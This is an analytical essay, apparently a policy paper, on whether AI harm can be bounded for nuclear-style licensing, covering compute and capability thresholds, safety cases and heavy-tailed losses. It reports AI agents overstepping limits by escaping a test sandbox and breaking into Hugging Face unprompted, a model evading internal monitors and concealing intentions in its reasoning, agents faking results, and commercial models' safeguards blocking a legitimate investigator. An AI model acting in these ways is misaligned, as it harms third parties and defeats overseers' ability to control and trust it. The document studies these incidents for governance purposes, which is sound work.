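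The damage depends on how many computers fetch the package, what those computers can access, and how soon somebody removes it. The same package would be a nuisance on 15 hobbyists' laptops but could be a disaster on 15 machines that control payments. The count of 15 is therefore a better measure of how far the package spread than of how severe the incident was.

OpenAI's agents did something similar inside the company's own network. They put altered software under the name of a trusted file, where other programs could have fetched it, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did. The code ran on 15 computers in the previous case and apparently none in this one, and both numbers depended on what other people's computers happened to request.

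This kind of harm becomes diffuse if the package is popular, and it requires no persuasion or accomplice. It also complicates the idea of a release, because radioactive material thins out as it travels, whereas every computer that fetches a package gets a complete copy.

### Testing the claim that AI harm is human-mediated

Nobody at OpenAI wanted or told its agents to attack Hugging Face. The company describes the incident as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". If "human-mediated" means that a person must choose the harm, or at least choose the action that causes it, the incident is a counterexample.

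A weaker version of the claim holds, because people made several decisions that allowed the incident to happen. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards. A team there had noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents in late May. On 27 June, after an alert, staff on call connected suspicious activity to an earlier run of the same test and advised that it did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

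OpenAI's later experiments suggest that these decisions mattered a good deal. When the company gave the model the instructions and software used in its public ChatGPT product, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also believes that its present system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, but it made that judgment already knowing what the monitor should find.

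Nuclear accidents also depend on people's decisions. Operators ignore alarms and managers postpone repairs, yet the NRC can still calculate what would happen if a core melted, because these decisions come before the release and affect its likelihood. Human-mediated harm differs because it depends on a choice made after the hazard has left the developer's control, such as the spy's decision to approve an intrusion. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents were still on OpenAI's computers, but once they reached the internet, the harm could continue without any person's choice. The next people whose decisions affected the harm were those at Hugging Face who detected the intrusion and closed it off.

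The agents' route nevertheless ran through systems that OpenAI did not control. A reactor's three barriers all belong to the plant, so the applicant can describe and test them. OpenAI, by contrast, controlled only the first barrier, the sandbox and the network around it. The later barriers were the defences of Hugging Face and of other companies and their customers, and an applicant for an AI licence could hardly prove that those would hold.

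The agents also searched for weaknesses, which makes them more like an attacker at a nuclear plant than a cloud of caesium. They found several previously unknown flaws, both in software on OpenAI's network and at Hugging Face. No list of known failures would have included these flaws, which is the difficulty Wisakanto and colleagues describe.

The term "human-mediated" is accurate for espionage and persuasion but too narrow for premise 4. It would be more defensible to say that AI harm usually passes through people or systems outside the developer's control. No law of physics would let a regulator predict the weaknesses of Hugging Face's servers from a description of the model. The servers are still easier to study than a voter or a spy, because their owner can examine them and repair any weaknesses found. This does not settle whether the harm can be kept below an upper limit.

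### What a regulator would need to know, and who knows it

A nuclear regulator gets most of the information it needs from the applicant, and the rest from weather records and the census. The information an AI regulator would need is scattered among parties who may have no contact with one another.

| Link in the pathway | What the regulator would need to know | Who holds the information |
|---|---|---|
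| The model and its safeguards | What it can do with particular tools and alongside other agents; which safeguards are running | The developer |
| A malicious user | Who they are, what they want, and what other tools and helpers they have | The user; a developer sees only activity on its own service |
| People who receive persuasive messages | How many there are, how they respond and what they do next | The campaign and the messaging platform, each in part |
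| Systems that carry the harm | Their weaknesses, exposed passwords and links to other systems | Each system's owner, in part |
| Victims | What an intruder took or changed, and what it cost them | The victims, often only after an investigation |

In the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, the evidence was split between two companies. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders but could not tell whose agents they were. OpenAI had the agents' own records but did not connect them with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. The link became clear when the two companies compared stolen credentials and found that some matched. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its log with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used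 a model running on its own computers.

Outside investigators can fill some of the gaps, but on terms the developer sets. OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. METR believes that no information important to its conclusions was removed, apart from the cases it points out. It also acknowledged that its concern not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting choices. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

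METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. A licensing authority could make investigators' access a condition of the licence, so that they would no longer need an invitation.

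Information about misuse is patchier. Anthropic could describe GTG-1002's activity in detail because it had records of the group's work with Claude, but it could not see any use the group made of other companies' models. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not even list systematically the ways someone might misuse their systems. A regulator could fairly easily require such a list from an applicant, but it would be much harder to find out who would actually attempt these misuses and what they intend.

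Some of the most important facts were unknown to everyone, including Hugging Face, which could not have told a regulator about undiscovered flaws in its software. An authority that licenses AI developers would also have no obvious power over a company whose only connection with the model is that agents might one day break into its systems.

However, OpenAI's own records contained an earlier sign. In late May, agents in unrelated training work had found exposed Hugging Face credentials on the internet and used them to create a project on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected with the July attack, but a regulator who received reports of such near misses could have asked Hugging Face, about six weeks before the break-in, to look for exposed credentials.

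## Whether AI harm has an upper limit

A regulator that had traced every pathway from a model to its victims would still want to know how bad the outcome could be. For a reactor, the inventory supplies the start of an answer, since an accident cannot release more than the core holds. The equivalent for AI would be a *consequence bound*, an upper limit on harm that somebody can derive from known properties of the model. The argument that there is no such bound has three premises:

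1. A model's output is not a fixed stock that runs out.
2. Harm grows with the number of users and connected systems.
3. Some intermediaries, such as a pathogen or self-spreading malware, multiply after release.

### Chains that shrink and chains that grow

A reactor's barriers can only reduce a release, whereas the links in a pathway from an AI model can also increase the harm:

number of victims = first recipients × m₁ × m₂ × …

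where each *m* is the average number of people or computers to which one link passes the harm on. Many of these numbers are well below 1, because most people who receive a fraudulent email delete it. Others are above 1. The malicious package from Anthropic's misconfigured test ran on 15 systems, so *m* was 15 for that link. If an *m* can exceed 1 by an amount nobody knows, the quantity at the start of the chain doesn't limit the quantity at the end.

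The claim about a fixed stock is correct but incomplete. A model is a file of numbers, and answering a question doesn't change the file. Hardware does limit how fast a model can answer, and a developer could work out the most text its servers can produce in a day. But that amount is a poor measure of harm, because a page of text may be a birthday poem or a working program for breaking into a bank, whereas one becquerel of caesium-137 is much like another. The limit also no longer applies if somebody copies the model onto other machines.

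### One user and a million users

Suppose one person uses a model on a laptop with no internet connection. If the model gives bad medical advice and the user follows it, the harm probably stops with the user. Now suppose a million people use the same model, and each has a one in a thousand chance of being harmed by a mistake it makes. If the mistakes are independent, about 1,000 people would be harmed, and the number would rarely be below 900 or above 1,100.

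The users may instead all be exposed to the same hidden fault, which has one chance in a thousand of harming all of them at once. The average is still 1,000 victims, but usually nobody is harmed and occasionally a million people are. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn of this kind of shared weakness in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare it to the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, which let worms, programs that copy themselves between machines, exploit the same flaws on many computers.

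The number of users, however, is a poor guide to the worst case. A single user with a laboratory and a dangerous aim is more likely to start a disaster than a million people who use a model offline to correct their spelling. Having more users can also reduce harm, because somebody is likely to notice a fault sooner.

### A leaked fact and a leaked pathogen

If a model reveals a dangerous recipe, the recipe can reach millions of people within a day at almost no cost, but it harms nobody until a reader with the means to use it decides to do so.

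A pathogen needs no such decision. Its spread depends on the *reproduction number*, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. If R stays below 1, the outbreak dies out, and one original case leads to an average total of

1 ÷ (1 − R) cases,

which is 2 cases when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is 2, the tenth round of infection brings 1,024 new cases for each original one. Growth then slows as the pathogen runs out of people to infect. In the simplest model of an epidemic, the share of the population that ever catches the disease, *z*, satisfies

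z = 1 − e^(−Rz),

which gives about 80% when R is 2.

The harm from an outbreak has an upper limit even when the pathogen multiplies freely. An epidemiologist could calculate that limit from the pathogen and the population, but not from a description of the AI model that helped someone make the pathogen. The leaked recipe does less harm at first, but it may stay available long after an outbreak would have ended.

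### How far NotPetya and CrowdStrike's update spread

Two software failures show how far harm can spread through connected computers. Neither involved an AI model.

The British and American governments blame the Russian military for NotPetya, a program that destroyed data while imitating ransomware. On 27 June 2017 the attackers distributed it inside an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many firms used for filing taxes in Ukraine. NotPetya then spread across each firm's network through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March. It also collected passwords from infected machines, which let it into patched computers. Microsoft found infections in 64 countries besides Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

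NotPetya stopped spreading because it ran out of computers it could reach, not because anyone switched it off. It searched for computers to infect mainly inside the networks it had entered and on networks linked to them, and it made each infected computer unusable after about an hour. Maersk recovered partly through luck. The company found only one surviving copy of the records that control who may log in, at an office in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before NotPetya could reach it.

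CrowdStrike, an American security company, caused the second failure by accident. On 19 July 2024 it sent a faulty file to Windows computers that ran its software. The file made the software try to read a 21st piece of data where the program had supplied only 20, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Staff had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest 500 American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

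CrowdStrike could have calculated an upper limit on the number of crashes beforehand, because the faulty file could crash only machines that ran its software and the company knew how many there were. It could not have calculated the harm in the same way, because a crash matters far more in an operating theatre than on an advertising screen. Calculating an upper limit for NotPetya would have required a map of the connections between thousands of companies' networks, which nobody had. In both cases, any limit depended on how the software spread, so an engineer who examined only CrowdStrike's faulty file would have learned that it crashed computers, but not how many.

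### Limits outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that such outside limits are strong. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, meaning that it may transform society, but over decades and with people still in control. One reason is slow adoption, which limits harm because a model can't mismanage a power station if the owner doesn't trust it with the controls. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, though it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Organisations adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. A program for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

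Slow adoption does little to restrain an attacker, however, because a criminal can use a model without first redesigning a company. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), by the same two writers, accepts this and relies on other limits to misuse. Attacking people with a pathogen requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Against fraudulent emails, the paper recommends filters and safer browsers, because a model that writes a persuasive message has no way to distinguish a user selling shoes from one stealing passwords.

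They find no AI equivalent of enriched uranium, a scarce ingredient that inspectors can count. They think a hostile state could match the best models within months. A regulator that wants to control an ingredient would therefore have to look further along the pathway to harm, for example at the materials for a pathogen, but many cyberattacks need no scarce material.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay of 2026 cites the history of computer worms as a reason for optimism. Early worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and for a time teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Defenders responded with automatic testing, faster fixes and rewards for people who reported flaws. This history suggests that defences can catch up, but it provides no estimate of how much damage occurs first.

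Narayanan and Kapoor expected countries that regulate AI poorly to suffer the resulting accidents mostly at home, as with nuclear power. This is more plausible for a hospital program or a self-driving car than for software that updates itself everywhere at once. CrowdStrike's mistake in the United States, for example, stopped computers on several continents within an hour or so.

After the break-ins of 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast models would improve at breaking into computers. These are large concessions. An agent that escapes during a test can do harm before anyone adopts the model, so slow adoption would not have limited that harm. They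 now think AI could plausibly shift the advantage in cybersecurity towards attackers.

They also argue that events have supported another of their points, because the agents misbehaved publicly while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, which gave society a warning. This is fair, although The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure. An early warning also helps only if people use the time to strengthen the outside limits.

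### Whether more autonomous systems weaken these limits

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict "speed limits" hold back its progress, and that developers can rely on controlling an AI system without making its aims safe. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the broader outlook behind such objections. People who hold this outlook expect that within a few years AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems, and that this will produce systems far more capable than any human. Such a system might have skills that attackers now lack and find ways around defences designed to stop people.

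The evidence from 2026 is strongest for computer attacks. India's national cyber agency, CERT-In, reported that AI developers had told it their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing, and had exceeded what their tasks authorised. *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force* (The New Indian Express, 2026), a commentary on the advisory, points out that none of the affected organisations seems to have noticed. The models had used passwords and connection settings that people had left exposed. If an organisation doesn't notice an intruder, its defences can't reliably limit what the intruder takes. But organisations can fix exposed passwords, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that better defences would help.

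CERT-In also found criminals using publicly available AI tools that cut the time between entering a system and doing the damage from days to a few hours. This matters because the limit on harm depends partly on how quickly people can respond. CrowdStrike wanted to stop its own update and knew where to find it, but the 78 minutes it took were still long enough to cause millions of crashes.

The same commentary reports a laboratory test in which models carried out key steps of spreading working AI systems from device to device. NotPetya was a fixed program and could not devise a new method when its built-in ones failed, but an AI worm might. The number of machines able to run a large model would still limit how far a worm carrying one could spread, and an analyst could estimate that number. NotPetya took up a few hundred kilobytes and could run on an ordinary PC, while a leading AI model needs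 far more memory and computing power. A smaller model could run on more machines, and a worm that used a model through a stolen account wouldn't need to copy the model at all.

There is less evidence that AI systems will soon improve themselves without people. METR examined Anthropic's internal figures and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of a recent acceleration in progress there, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The guess is hard to check because the figures are not public. The article also summarises a reply by the technologist Ramez Naam, who argues that AI can still automate only short stretches of research and that each further gain requires more computing power and money.

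In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk from July 2026, Narayanan (2026) said that his framework holds unless the trend breaks, for example through AI that improves itself. Two months later he wrote that people keep control because they still do the parts of the work that nobody can specify as a task, and that a fully closed loop of self-improvement could break that balance. So his disagreement with his critics is partly about whether and when this will happen, and less about whether it would matter.

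Skill, labour and response time are becoming weaker limits on harm in cybersecurity. On this evidence, the physical limits on making a pathogen have not weakened in the same way, because an AI agent on a server still needs a person or machine to handle the materials.

### No limit, no known limit, and no limit from the model alone

The word "unbounded" can mean three different things, and the evidence does not support them equally.

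The harm AI could do has an upper limit, since there are about eight billion people and a finite number of computers. A regulator cannot use this limit, because it is the same for every model. The absolute bound for a reactor, the release of its whole radioactive inventory, is similar, but it at least differs between large and small reactors.

Whether AI harm has a known limit depends on the pathway. If a model runs on one disconnected machine that controls a greenhouse, the owner knows the most it can ruin. For a popular software package, the number of computers that download it is a rough ceiling on how many a compromised version can infect directly. Nobody has a useful ceiling for espionage, or for an agent that can search the internet for weaknesses. This variation gives some support to the case for sector-specific rules over a nuclear framework in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation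 Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025).

The evidence best supports the claim that no upper limit on harm can be derived from a capable general-purpose model alone. The number of victims depends on the model's connections, defences, materials and people's choices, none of which are in the model's file. A weak model is a partial exception, because if it can do nothing that freely available tools can't already do, it adds little harm however many people use it.

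That exception is hard to extend to more capable models by testing them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capability scores as proxies for the hazard, which leave out the attacker's behaviour, the target and the exact route to harm. A regulator could use these scores to help estimate harm but would be wrong to treat them as the estimate.

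In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much the nuclear industry must pay in compensation after an accident. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that this cap does not limit the harm itself. Someone still bears any loss above the cap.

Premise 4 of the argument against the nuclear method therefore holds in a narrower form. Nothing in a capable model limits the harm it could cause, though its surroundings may. A regulator could sometimes set a bound on the harm from a model in a particular setting, if the regulator could also make sure that the model stayed there.

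### What heavy-tailed losses do to an average

Without an upper limit on harm, a regulator might use the average loss, which is useful when extreme cases are only a little larger than ordinary ones. For example, adding the tallest person in the country to a group of a thousand adults hardly changes the group's average height. But losses that multiply through connected systems can be *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large losses are rare but account for most of the total.

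The *Pareto distribution* is the simplest mathematical description of such losses. It gives the chance that a loss exceeds some amount *x*:

chance of a loss above x = (minimum loss ÷ x)^α

The *tail exponent*, α, determines how quickly large losses become rare, and a smaller exponent makes them more common. The mean, or average, loss is

mean = minimum loss × α ÷ (α − 1), if α is greater than 1.

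With a minimum loss of $1 million, the results are:

| Tail exponent | Mean loss | Chance that a loss exceeds $1 billion | Share of the mean due to losses above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $3 million | 1 in 32,000 | 3% |
| 1.1 | $11 million | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
| 1 | infinite | 1 in 1,000 | no finite mean to divide |

Ordinary losses look much the same in the first two rows. The median loss is about $1.6 million at an exponent of 1.5 and about $1.9 million at 1.1. But a loss as large as NotPetya's $10 billion is about 40 times as likely at 1.1 as at 1.5. An analyst who had seen only ordinary incidents would struggle to tell the two cases apart.

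The mean becomes infinite at an exponent of 1 because losses ten times as large are only a tenth as likely. Losses between $1 million and $10 million contribute about $2.3 million to the mean. Losses between $10 million and $100 million contribute the same amount, and so does every tenfold range above that, without limit. With an exponent below 1, each range contributes more than the one before it.

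Real losses are finite, so the mean has to be calculated with an upper limit. If the exponent is 1 and losses are capped at $10 billion, so that anything larger counts as $10 billion, the mean is about $10 million. Raising the limit to $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy, raises the mean to about $19 million. At an exponent of 0.5, the same change raises the mean from about $200 million to about $20 billion. The mean therefore depends on the upper limit that the regulator could not find, and it depends on that limit far more strongly when the exponent is well below 1.

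A record of past incidents doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the true exponent is 1.1 and a regulator has a record of 500 incidents. There is about a 78% chance that none of them exceeded $1 billion. If none did, the recorded average would be around $5.5 million, half the true average. The regulator might think the technology was safer than it is, because the rare loss that accounts for much of the risk had not happened yet. If the 501st incident then cost $10 billion, the recorded average would jump to about $25 million, more than twice the true average.

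Nobody has recorded enough large losses from AI to estimate the exponent or to show that the Pareto distribution fits them. Touzet and colleagues also name heavy tails and sparse data as difficulties, and want developers to keep updating their risk models as incidents and test results come in. Until there is better evidence, a regulator would do better to ask for the probability of a loss above a stated size, such as $1 billion. That probability is finite whatever the exponent, although estimating it would still require evidence about large losses.

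## Deciding by compute, capability and safety case

A regulator can examine a model and its developer's precautions without an estimate of the harm the model could do. Laws in Europe and the United States already single out models by the amount of computation used to train them. OpenAI and Anthropic test what a model can do before deciding how strongly to protect it, and OpenAI has begun to write structured arguments that its models are safe. None of these methods estimates how much harm a particular model could do, although several of the rules include figures for deaths and damage.

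### Counting the computation

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The unit is a single operation, such as multiplying two numbers. For a language model, engineers commonly estimate the total as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. That comes to

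6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is above the European threshold but only about a third of the American one.

| Law | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Harm named in the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold | "Systemic risk", with no figure for deaths or damage |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
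| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same revenue test as California | Same figures as California |

In Europe, exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model for other reasons, such as the number of businesses that use it. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 set the casualty threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but amendments later brought it into line with California's. Anthropic's draft federal bill uses the same two figures.

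Under SB 53, the harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escapes the control of its developer or user. The spies who used Claude in 2025 approved each intrusion themselves, so their campaign might not have counted, however much damage it did.

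Computation and revenue, rather than the figures for deaths and damage, determine which models these laws cover. A large developer must then explain how it would assess the risk of harm on the scale of those figures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses the American and European duties together by using "systemic" risk to mean both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks.

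A compute threshold resembles the limit of 10 tonnes of fuel in the NRC's proposed rule for very small reactors. In both cases, the applicant knows the quantity in advance, and an inspector can check it against records. But the amount of fuel also enters the dose calculation. If two cores of the same design have run equally long, the one with twice as much fuel holds twice as much caesium-137. If the same share escapes in the same weather, everyone downwind receives twice the dose from caesium.

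Nobody has a formula that converts training computation into a number of victims. More computation has usually produced more capable models, but the relation is loose and, unlike the energy content of a tonne of uranium, changes over time. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then three years after someone trained a model with 10²⁶ operations, another developer could match it with 1.25 × 10²⁵, an eighth of the American threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a change of this kind, in which advances in step-by-step reasoning can give models new abilities with less additional training than before.

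A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide which developers an authority should examine, but a poor basis for approving a model.

### What the developers test for

A *capability threshold* is a level of measured or judged ability at which a developer must add stronger safeguards or stop. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, uses two levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing ways of doing severe harm, and it needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could introduce unprecedented ways of doing severe harm, and it needs strong safeguards during development as well, even if the company has no plans to release it.

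The framework sets these levels for three kinds of ability:

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention when connected to equipment |
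| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attacks from only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

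The threshold for helping a novice with biology or chemistry depends on *uplift*, which is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with the other tools available. OpenAI measures uplift against a fixed baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. If the baseline were the latest tools, it would include other AI models, and each new model might look like only a small step.

OpenAI is less strict about baselines when it decides what to release. According to Fortune (2025), it has said it would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The rival's release would not change the abilities of OpenAI's model, but the model would add less risk because attackers could already use the rival's. A licensing authority would have reason to be wary of this argument, since two developers could each cite the other's release to justify their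 own next one.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and more capable attackers, such as a team with expert support and moderate resources. The policy describes the possible damage from a novel weapon as far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

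### Where the thresholds include a judgement about harm

OpenAI defines *severe harm* as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2023 edition of its *Preparedness Framework* used a similar financial figure but, for casualties, referred only to "many individuals".

OpenAI's thresholds are at least 40 times those in American state law for harm to people and at least 200 times for financial loss. NotPetya cost more than $10 billion, so it would have met California's financial threshold if the losses counted as property damage, but it would have fallen far short of OpenAI's. OpenAI says its other safety work covers many less serious harms, but a regulator that adopted its thresholds unchanged would also adopt its view of which disasters deserve the strictest treatment.

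The judgement about harm also varies between thresholds. OpenAI's framework refers to possible "millions of deaths" for Critical ability in biology, "catastrophe" without a number for Critical ability in cybersecurity, and a loss of effective oversight for Critical ability in self-improvement. High ability in biology means more frequent attacks with known kinds of weapon, but the framework doesn't include an estimate of how many people such an attack might kill. Anthropic's CB-2 is closer to a consequence estimate because it compares the possible damage with a known event.

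In each case, the company judges the possible harm once, when it writes the threshold, and not for each model. The IAEA's 8 kg threshold for plutonium works similarly, but inspectors can weigh plutonium, whereas a company has to test a model to find out whether it has reached a threshold.

OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which abilities need thresholds. The company must be able to measure the ability, and there must be a plausible route from it to harm. That harm must be severe, impossible to cause with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion fits the last criterion poorly because its effects can build up slowly over many conversations. In 2025 the company moved persuasion out of the framework and into its rules for using its products. An ability can therefore do a great deal of harm and still have no capability threshold.

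### The decisions on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra has been the framework's hardest test so far. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had Critical ability in cybersecurity. After further tests, it concluded on 1 September that the model was the first to reach that level.

Some of the evidence came from automated tests. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web programs. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model involved in the Hugging Face attack,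 and discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra found a way to run commands on a computer when the browser opened a web page file, and a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of the operating system.

OpenAI still had to use judgement to get from these results to a Critical rating. The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but OpenAI's most detailed published evidence concerns a small number of products. The company made the cautious choice and gave Astra the stricter rating. The tests show that Astra can break into well-defended computers, but not how many computers an attacker could reach or what the damage would cost.

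Under the framework, development should halt at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI halted only some of the work. It paused certain training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and held back a large training run until 28 August. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after the Critical rating, with limits on access to the most advanced cyber abilities. *Path to Astra* describes the specific safeguards but gives no general Critical standard that an outsider could check them against. In August the company was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

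OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests, chose the safeguards and decided that they were sufficient. It may have been right that Astra was safe enough to release, but under a licensing system the authority would have to decide at least whether the safeguards were sufficient.

### Arguing that a model is unable to do the harm

An authority could ask the developer to justify its decision with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the method comes from older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using it for decisions to develop a system and decisions to deploy it. Deployment can mean letting customers use a model on the developer's computers or publishing the model's file for anyone to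 copy. An argument that relies on banning abusive accounts could work only if the model stays on the developer's computers.

The simplest safety case is an *inability argument*:

1. To cause severe harm in a particular way, a person would need the model to have a certain ability.
2. Tests show that the model lacks this ability, even when the testers try hard to bring it out.
3. The model therefore adds no significant risk of that harm.

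The developer does not need to estimate how bad the harm would be. If *p* is the likelihood of the harm and *c* is its consequence,

added risk = (*p* with the model − *p* without it) × *c*.

If the model does not change *p*, the added risk is zero whether *c* is a hundred deaths or a million. An inability argument therefore does not need an upper limit on harm, which nobody can derive from the model alone.

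Testing cannot show that the difference is exactly zero. Suppose a model fails all 300 attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent, the testers can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 1%. A model with a success rate of 0.1% would fail all 300 attempts about three times in four, but an attacker who made 3,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. If the possible harm is very large, even that small success rate matters. The argument that a model cannot do a task is much stronger when the model also fails at far easier ones.

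Until recently, OpenAI mainly used inability arguments. In the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, it wrote that its "models' own limitations" had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, since even without safeguards they could not pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but that it expected this to change soon. Less than a year later, in February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity, so it could no longer use the inability argument in that area, and it could not use the argument for Astra.

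### Arguing that the safeguards are enough

For a capable model, the developer has to argue that its safeguards prevent the harm. OpenAI considered two ways Astra could cause severe harm in cybersecurity: a malicious user could direct it, or it could take unauthorised actions by itself.

OpenAI guards against malicious users by training Astra to refuse dangerous requests, checking conversations with separate programs and investigating suspicious activity. In tests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

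That is a large improvement, but whether it is large enough is hard to judge. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would get past the refusals at least once about 59% of the time. The true figure could be lower if OpenAI's other safeguards stopped the attacker first, or higher if the attacker learned from each failure.

An 8.5% failure rate is something like a containment's leak rate, except that an engineer knows what is leaking and can calculate the dose. No similar calculation exists for the requests that get past Astra's refusals, because one might produce nothing useful and another a working attack on a hospital.

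OpenAI tested for unauthorised actions with a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models the hardest tasks from the test that the agents in that incident had been taking, and planted targets that a model could attack instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating intentions in its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to sabotage certain tasks, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors.

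OpenAI assumes that a model above its capability threshold could do severe harm if its safeguards failed, rather than estimating the consequences. It then judges whether the safeguards make that harm unlikely enough, or, in its words, "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The AEC made a similar judgement in 1962 about how well containments would hold.

### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case written just before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, which happened during internal testing. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and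 admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complexity that developers did not design.

The guidelines cover three kinds of precaution, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*:

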